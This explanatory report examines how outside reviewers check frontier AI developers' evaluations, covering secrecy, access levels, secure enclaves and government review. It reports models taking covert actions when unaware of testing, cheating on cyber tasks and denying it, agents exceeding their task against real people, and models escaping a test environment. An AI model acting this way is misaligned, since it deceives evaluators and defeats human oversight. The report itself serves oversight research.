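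A transcript in which the model fails is usually much less useful to an attacker than one in which it succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, partly for this reason, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That openness would help reviewers, because claims of inability are the hardest to check. But a model may fail a task and still get one dangerous step right, so someone has to read the transcript before releasing it.

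Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement, so the Forum put these methods in the middle tier. It suggests that developers could still report how many hours they spent on elicitation, or say in general terms that the model had tools. Without such facts, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a half-hearted test. But if the full method leaked, anyone with access to the same model could try to repeat the result, and a rival could use the method to improve its own product.

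An attacker can exploit a safeguard weakness immediately, but the danger usually ends when the developer fixes it. The Forum accepts wider sharing of the details after the fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit gives less protection if people have downloaded the model, since the developer cannot fix their copies.

Anyone with access to a model that does not refuse harmful requests could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues describe, as an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who gets such a model to help with a cyberattack. Stolen weights are worse, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, retrain it and pass on copies. Reviewers rarely need a copy of the weights, because they can work on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Even then, according to Charnock and colleagues, someone with deep access to a model's internals might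 be able to reconstruct parts of it.

### Four reasons for secrecy

A developer may withhold material to prevent misuse, theft of the model, a spoiled test or damage to its business. People often call all of these reasons "security", but a reason that justifies keeping something from the public may not justify keeping it from a vetted reviewer.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to keep hazardous details from the public, but it rarely justifies excluding every outsider. A biosecurity specialist may already know more about a pathogen than the transcript contains. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The risk can still justify withholding hazardous details from a particular reviewer who cannot store them safely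 or does not need them, such as a statistician who is only checking the error bars on a virology test.

The risk that a model's weights will be stolen can justify refusing even a vetted reviewer a copy, because one careless holder could let them leak and a leak can't be undone. That risk does not justify barring the reviewer from using the model on the developer's own machines, and it has no bearing on who may read a threat scenario or a table of scores.

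A test is spoiled if its questions end up in training data, which is why Anthropic used unpublished data in the Dyno tasks. Evaluators have good reason to keep their questions from the public, especially from people who train models, but a reviewer who reads the questions without sharing them does no damage. For the same reason, a reviewer who writes a new test should not show it to the developer beforehand, and if the test runs on the developer's servers, the reviewer has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

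Commercial interests deserve some protection too. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer can reasonably ask for a confidentiality agreement or object to a reviewer with ties to a rival, but these concerns do not justify excluding reviewers in general.

The wish to avoid embarrassment is a much weaker reason for secrecy. Part of a reviewer's job is to find embarrassing things, and the public has an interest in them too. The one respectable argument for privacy here rests on a study of the US Federal Reserve, cited by Bostrom, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of policy meetings stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. That could justify keeping reviewers' discussions private, but it doesn't justify withholding evidence from reviewers.

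### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists argued publicly about these questions more than a decade before AI developers did. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011, two teams with US government funding submitted papers describing genetic changes that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. The US government asked an independent expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether and how the results should be published.

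The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. On December 20, 2011, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". The board also wanted the papers to explain the likely public health benefits and the safety precautions. The recommendation was unanimous but not binding, and the board's members called it unprecedented in the life sciences. Readers would still learn that such a virus was possible, so in Bostrom's terms the board accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard.

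Laboratories that monitor flu could use the missing details to look for the same changes in wild viruses, so the journals' editors would consider cutting the papers only if those laboratories could still get the full versions. American officials began looking for a way to send them privately. As the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) explains, the government's accepted way of restricting fundamental research was to classify it, and classified papers would have been hard to send to health officials around the world.

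On February 16 and 17, 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 participants in Geneva. Some had been directly involved with the studies, and others represented countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted papers and agreed that redaction was "not viable" in this case. Nobody had settled who would qualify for the full details, which organisation would decide, or how laboratories in many countries would keep them confidential. The laws were complicated and the health need was urgent. According to the WHO report, a knowledgeable scientist could also work out the missing parts without much difficulty because the methods were not new.

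The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. New field data, not yet public, suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be holding back health information. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) recalls that members asked about the secure channel at the same meeting and learned that officials had still not found one.

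The six dissenters thought that the altered virus in the Fouchier paper did spread through the air between ferrets, that it appeared to be as pathogenic as the original, and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit from the paper soon. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. On April 20, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the US health secretary agreed with the majority.

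Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that the health minister had told parliament that sending the details outside the European Union required an export licence. The government granted the licence in late April. Fouchier's employer later challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence. The courts therefore never settled whether a government may require a licence to publish such research.

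Restricted sharing failed for the flu papers, but this is weaker evidence against closed review of AI evaluations than it seems, because the flu details had to reach laboratories in many countries, while a dozen people might be enough to check a biology evaluation. Small groups did read all the flu details, first on the board and then in Geneva.

The board's reversal should still make people cautious about the verdicts of such groups. In late 2011 its members unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full. A few months later, with clearer papers and more data, two-thirds of them favoured publishing even the more contentious one. One author had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when it spread through the air. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that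 Kawaoka attributed the reversal to a better understanding of the work's value for public health. Outsiders could not fully judge whether the reversal was justified, because some of the new evidence was unpublished and the board had also received a classified security briefing.

The board could change its mind only because it had first withheld the details. If the journals had printed everything in 2011 and the dissenters had proved right, nobody could have made the details secret again. This is a good argument for withholding biological details until someone competent has checked them, but a weaker one for withholding them indefinitely, since the delay in this case also kept possibly useful information from the people watching for a pandemic.

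In its draft report of November 2012, the board listed four features that might justify restricting a flu paper: the research produces a virus that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials. The list would suit evaluation transcripts fairly well, but the fourth feature can change as AI improves. A transcript that is useless to a novice today might be enough for a novice with a better model next year. NSABB conceded that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments", as its own split vote had shown.

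### What secrecy can hide

Companies in other industries have hidden bad results without an information hazard to cite. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer with an unwelcome biology result could claim that publishing it would be dangerous, which is a much better excuse for silence than either company had.

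Secrecy can hide poor work as well as dishonest work. McCaslin and colleagues find that developers' reports often leave out basic facts about how they ran their tests. Their checklist includes the number of questions, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, and whether its safeguards were on, since a model that refuses to answer can appear unable to. None of these facts would help anyone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and removed or changed criteria that might force developers to reveal sensitive information, so developers can hardly cite information hazards as a reason to omit the number of questions.

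No one can retract a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous, or a working attack on equipment that its owners cannot update, whereas outsiders can correct a misleading report later, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's account of the July 2026 attack. Those few details should be withheld even if this limits public scrutiny somewhat. But the developer usually decides which details to withhold, and a bad result would embarrass it, so someone outside the company has to see the withheld material just to confirm that it is hazardous.

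## How much of the model and the evidence a reviewer sees

A developer that lets an outsider check its evaluations must decide what the outsider may do with the model, what to tell them about it, and how long to give them. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate decisions, because one kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. A reviewer who can only send prompts and read the answers will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, even if they have the full training data. A reviewer with only a few days will not get through a large archive of records, however open the developer is.

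A reviewer can have one of three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. With white-box access, the reviewer can see and alter the model's internal states as it runs.

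A developer can share information about the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, its own evaluations, and the safeguards, and it can be more or less open about each. For its own evaluations, the least it can offer is an attestation, a signed statement without the supporting evidence. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, but METR could not tell from it whether the internal tests were any good.

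### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three packages, AL1 to AL3. Each includes the access in the one before it.

| Level | Main additions | What a reviewer can newly detect | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers; written reasoning; versions without refusals or filters; basic facts about training, safeguards and internal tests; at least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities; whether a failure was really a refusal | Misuse of a model that does not refuse |
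| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the reviewer's own data; next-token probabilities; the filters' responses; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Abilities that prompting fails to bring out; smaller differences in performance; gaps in the filters | Someone works out the model's size and design, or leaks a way past the filters |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal states, which the reviewer can change; the filters themselves; full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Abilities and behaviour that never show in the answers; errors in the developer's own tests | Someone reconstructs parts of the model, or leaks hazardous transcripts |

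At AL1, a reviewer can run the same task on a version of the model that refuses and one that does not, and read the model's reasoning to see whether it tried and failed. But nobody can try every prompt, and the result depends heavily on how skilfully the prompts are written.

Fine-tuning, or brief further training on examples of a task, reduces that dependence at AL2, because a jump in the score can reveal an ability that the prompts missed. However, training examples that unlock a harmful ability would also be useful to an attacker. The next-token probabilities make measurements more precise. On a multiple-choice question, a reviewer can read off how likely the model was to pick each answer, while a black-box tester would have to ask the question many times and count the answers. The time saved partly makes up for a short deadline.

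White-box access lets a reviewer look for an ability or intention without waiting for it to appear in an answer. The reviewer can search the model's internal states for a pattern that accompanies deception, or change those states and watch what the model does. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have exposed behaviour in open models that prompting missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the benefits of AL3 for closed models, which matter most, are still a plausible extrapolation from open ones.

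Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for larger jumps where the release decision depends on the results. They think leading developers could already offer AL2 without much risk. But the developer has to judge how capable the model is before choosing the level, and an outside review is supposed to test that judgement. A developer that underestimates its model would give the reviewer too little access to find the mistake.

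### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer may meet this requirement by following best practice, meaning the methods developers accept as the best ways to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer may also meet it by going further and using the state of the art, which is the forefront of research, or further still with more innovative processes.

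Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but they warn that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. If best practice depends on what developers accept, an industry that routinely gives reviewers little access could also keep the standard low. The Code is more specific about a developer's own testers, whose access should include the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal states.

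The Code treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Actual reviews have been much shorter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even AL1, the lowest level, includes 20 business days, so that review fell below it regardless of what else Anthropic provided.

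Having less time limits what a reviewer can find. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and do some basic red teaming, but they usually cannot design a new test, build software tools around the model or repeat a run that went wrong. During a longer review, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the reviewer may test a version rather different from the one the public gets. A short recheck of the final version would solve much of this problem.

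There is little evidence that later releases came close to the standard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, reports that until recently outsiders often tested the final version shortly before release. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, also lists Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, as lacking the time and access for rigorous work. Neither statement gives a number of days, so some reviews may have been longer. In November four outside assessors signed agreements with OpenAI to work more closely with it, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

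### Why more access does not always mean more assurance

A reviewer who sees a great deal may still be unable to support the conclusion that matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An AAL-4 audit could establish that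 the company had not deceived the auditors about anything important.

An auditor needs access to reach a given level of assurance, but access does not guarantee it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could swap in a different version of the model between the outside test and the release. A reviewer with complete white-box access to the tested version would then have learned very little about the released one. Giving each version a fixed identifier would help, and the identifier need not reveal anything about the design, but someone would still have to check that the developer attached it honestly.

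METR and Redwood's investigation of the July 2026 attack had a similar weakness. The investigators read internal records that outsiders almost never see, but they could give little assurance about the months outside the period OpenAI set.

Black-box access can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one clear success proves it. To support a claim that the model lacks the ability, the reviewer needs to know that the elicitation was good, that the model was not deliberately underperforming, and that this is the model the developer will release. Greater access helps with the first two, but confirming the third requires checking the company as well as the model.

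Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to get useful results now that important AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Such a promise is hard for the public to value because "outside experts had access" could describe a month of white-box testing or an afternoon with a chatbot. Readers would learn more from being told which claim the experts checked, what they relied on the company for, and what result would have changed their minds.

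Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want them to state explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If a developer gives a model new tools a month after the review, a finding that the model could not complete an attack without those tools may no longer be of much use, even though the reviewers made no mistake.

### The argument for white-box access

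A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a black-box tester has few ways to detect this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume this problem affects every black-box result.

In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. A tester who relied on the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the problem by nearly half.

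A model's reasoning does not always reveal that it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal states of a later model, Mythos Preview, and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned this in its reasoning in only 0.8%. With another technique, which puts internal states into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in two models, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

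These results are a good case for giving reviewers more than ordinary black-box access, but they do not all support the same kind of access. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's reasoning, but not to see everything inside the model. The argument for seeing internal states depends more on analyses that Anthropic ran on its own models. Apollo is also mainly concerned with deceptive models that escape human control. The figures measure covert behaviour and awareness of tests, not how often a model hides an ability to help with a biological weapon. The same tools could be used to look for that, and would probably help in some cases.

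Apollo asks for access to the model's raw written reasoning, its internal states, and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune it. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This rule would be easier to keep up to date than a list of methods. A developer that has already built a tool for suppressing test awareness, for example, can hardly call it impractical when outsiders ask for it. But the rule would help outside evaluators little at a company whose own testing was superficial.

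Developers mainly object that deep access might help someone reconstruct or steal a model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that next-token probabilities alone can reveal something about a model's size and design. Each outside organisation with deep access also gives attackers another target. Leading models are expensive to train, and governments increasingly treat their theft as a national security problem.

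Evaluators make mistakes too. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an August incident in which AI agents, given internet access for a cyber evaluation, went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work. The incident didn't involve white-box access, but it supports the developers' more general point that deep access is only as safe as the reviewer's precautions.

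The objection is much weaker if the reviewer works on the developer's own servers. Apollo accepts that this takes dedicated infrastructure and leaves the technical details to researchers, so a developer could fairly ask for time to build it. Needing that time would not justify refusing the forms of grey-box access that already exist.

### Safeguards for the developer

An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers is the most important safeguard. The reviewer sends an instruction, such as to fine-tune the model on some examples or to measure its internal states while it answers a question. The developer's servers carry it out and return the result. The reviewer never receives the model itself, but the results can still reveal something about it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest legal agreements to deal with this and, more speculatively, software that detects the systematic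 questioning needed to reconstruct a model. The reviewer can only do what the interface allows, so a poor interface restricts the review even if the developer refuses no requests.

A developer can set up a reading room on its premises for transcripts and internal reports. The reviewer passes a background check, leaves wireless devices outside and reads under supervision. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such arrangements. A reading room suits a reviewer who needs to judge whether a hazardous transcript supports a claim, but it is a poor place to reanalyse thousands of test results. A reviewer could do that on a secure computer, with the hazardous passages removed from the data.

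A least-privilege account gives a reviewer access only to the files and tools they need, and it can expire on an agreed date. Developers can go further and divide the work, so that a statistician sees only the scores, a virologist sees only the transcripts, and a leak by either does less damage. But some errors, such as a grader marking a dangerous answer as harmless, only show up when someone compares the scores with the transcripts, so at least one member of the team should have access to both.

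An audit trail records who logged in, which files they opened and what they ran. It may deter a dishonest reviewer and will help investigators after a leak, but it can't stop anyone from remembering what they read. It also shows the developer in detail how the reviewer works, and sometimes what questions are in the test.

### The reviewer's secrets

Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting difficulty a mutual privacy problem. They define it with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when both pairs overlap:

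P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need to see internal states of the model that its owner regards as trade secrets. The owner also wants to monitor the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, but monitoring would expose the test questions, which could then end up in training data.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's emissions software recognised official tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, which its designers could match to the published procedure. An AI developer would not need such detection software, because it usually knows when an outsider is testing its model and it controls the system throughout.

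Most outside testing takes place through an interface that the developer runs. The developer may promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator generally cannot verify this. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one. Evaluators are in a weak position to demand better terms because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse the review.

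Letting the developer see more of the evaluators' work could improve the tests. After METR (then called ARC) tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They would still prefer developers to give evaluators more information and let them work independently, even if evaluators waste some effort rediscovering what the company already knows. That seems the right choice when a review is meant to check the company. The two sides could also compare notes once the evaluator has recorded its first results.

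A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets could solve the privacy problem without new technology, if both sides trusted the same one. Secure enclaves offer another way. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the company that runs the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

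1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the cloud company cannot read.
3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is running. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
4. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Most of the software is public, so either party can build its own copy and check that the two match.
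5. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. Code runs only if both have approved it. Either party may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the overall scores, and then the parties shut it down.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried double-blind evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter models. AVERI tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators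 could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI had used only the old, public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

The pilot was progress, but it was a long way from a dangerous capability evaluation of a leading model. Both tests consisted of prompts, and an agent that works for hours with tools and internet access would be much harder to enclose. The parties also have to trust the chip makers, whose lowest-level software is secret, and assume that none of them will collude with the cloud company. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers' honesty and competence to protect them from Google.

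The enclave also makes misuse harder to notice, because the developer cannot see the prompts and so cannot tell whether someone is asking an unrestricted model for help with an attack. Releasing only the scores largely removes that danger, because a malicious evaluator would never see the model's answers. However, it also prevents honest evaluators from reading the transcripts to find out whether a low score meant that the model was incapable, had refused or was deliberately underperforming.

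## Review by government institutes

In November 2023 the UK set up the body now known as the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the first state organisation for testing the most advanced AI models. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since founded similar ones, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Governments are well placed to review evaluations because they already know how to guard secrets and can pass laws that require companies to cooperate. But they are also the reviewers most likely to want a dangerous capability for themselves.

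### London, Washington and Brussels

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the country's science department, according to its website. It has no legal power to make a company share anything. Developers voluntarily give it new models before release, and its own staff test them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

The AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On November 29, 2026, it wrote to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also told the government that current safety methods have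 "significant limitations". In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers developers its expertise and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

The American counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. It too depends on voluntary cooperation. An executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains.

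On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a framework for these tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary and concerned with models' ability to attack computers. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date.

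The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the three bodies with statutory power to demand access.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements and an executive order | The EU AI Act |
| What the developer hands over | Usually early access to the model | A preview of the model, on unpublished terms | Documents, and access to the model if the Office demands it |
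| Who tests | Its own staff | Federal staff, with some help from private firms | Its own staff or experts it appoints |
| Who receives the findings | The developer and the UK government | The US government, including the White House | The Commission |
| What the public sees | Selected results and much of the testing software | Very little since mid-2026 | Whatever the duty of confidentiality allows |

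### A recent British evaluation

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

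The institute could test the open models without their developers' permission, alter them as deeply as it liked, and work without a release deadline. Its results also suggest that if a developer restricts a closed model's hacking ability, the rest of the world may have a similar ability, without the restriction, in about half a year. Defenders could plan around that figure, although it is an average over particular tasks and the gap has already changed once.

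The institute has had much less time with closed models, such as about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Having only a week matters more if the model cheats on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in another of the institute's studies cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats may get a high score without having the ability, or may skip the hard part of a task it could have done. To tell which, someone has to read what the model did, which takes far longer than counting successes.

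### What a government can add

A government evaluator with a security clearance may be able to find out what attackers are trying to do, which a private evaluator has to guess when writing a threat scenario. If intelligence suggests that a group has the materials for a weapon but keeps failing at one laboratory step, the government evaluator can test whether a model helps with that step. No developer could put the reason for such a test in a system card, and most would not know it. The American board that reviewed the bird flu papers also received a classified briefing.

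Governments also receive unpublished reports from victims of attacks. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The MP Liam Byrne published the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but an evaluator who can read the individual reports is well placed to judge whether it does.

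UK AISI says the August 2026 accident in its own cyber tests affected only a small number of runs. Afterward, the institute reconsidered how it designs such tests and got the NCSC's help to strengthen its security. A nonprofit with 20 employees would probably struggle to get such help.

The third advantage is legal compulsion, which governments have used less than the others. A reviewer with this power would not have to accept whatever terms a developer offers.

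Citizens have some ways to hold a government reviewer to account. British MPs questioned Burnham about the institute's warning within a day of its arrival. In the US, Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act over the White House's testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A private auditor's refusal would have been harder to challenge.

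### The EU's powers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can investigate models but does not approve them before release.

The Commission chooses a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can start an investigation by sending the Office a "qualified alert". The Office can also act without one.

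The EU's AI Office would normally begin by demanding documents, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's tests and safeguards. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to run the tests.

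A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties remove much of a developer's excuse for refusing access. They also mean that the public may learn that an evaluation took place and what the Commission decided, but not enough to check the reasoning.

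The developers' duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to evaluate models and impose fines took effect a year later. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge them by results.

Review under the Act has two weaknesses that review by the British institute does not. Intelligence services belong to the member states, so the AI Office has less classified knowledge of its own. The Office also has less power over a model that no one has put on the European market. That matters because the models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 included an unreleased one, and UK AISI warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An ideal public reviewer would combine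 the Office's legal powers with the British institute's links to the security services, but none of the three bodies has both.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government more formal powers, though none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much access the government would have inside the companies and when it would have to approve a model.

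- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Its regulator would oversee evaluations and could block a model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, already included independent audits.
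- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, so an inconclusive evaluation could hold up a release.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

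Evaluators inside a company could see a model during development, before an approval requirement at release would apply. The SAFE AI draft therefore looks better suited than a licence to an incident like the July 2026 escape, which happened during internal testing. The advantage of a licence is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators who can only block a model must first find something wrong with it, so a false negative would leave them with no grounds to act.

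Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That may be its best feature, because the administration has been exercising a good deal of control over new models without a statute, and so without rules that developers, courts or voters could hold it to.

### Seventeen days without access

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI earlier that month and had announced that only a set of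 American organisations could use it.

A senior official told the news site Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, "because they're American companies". Giving defenders a head start is reasonable, since a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens anyone who has not yet fixed them. But Britain has systems to secure too, so the same argument would justify letting the NCSC see the models early.

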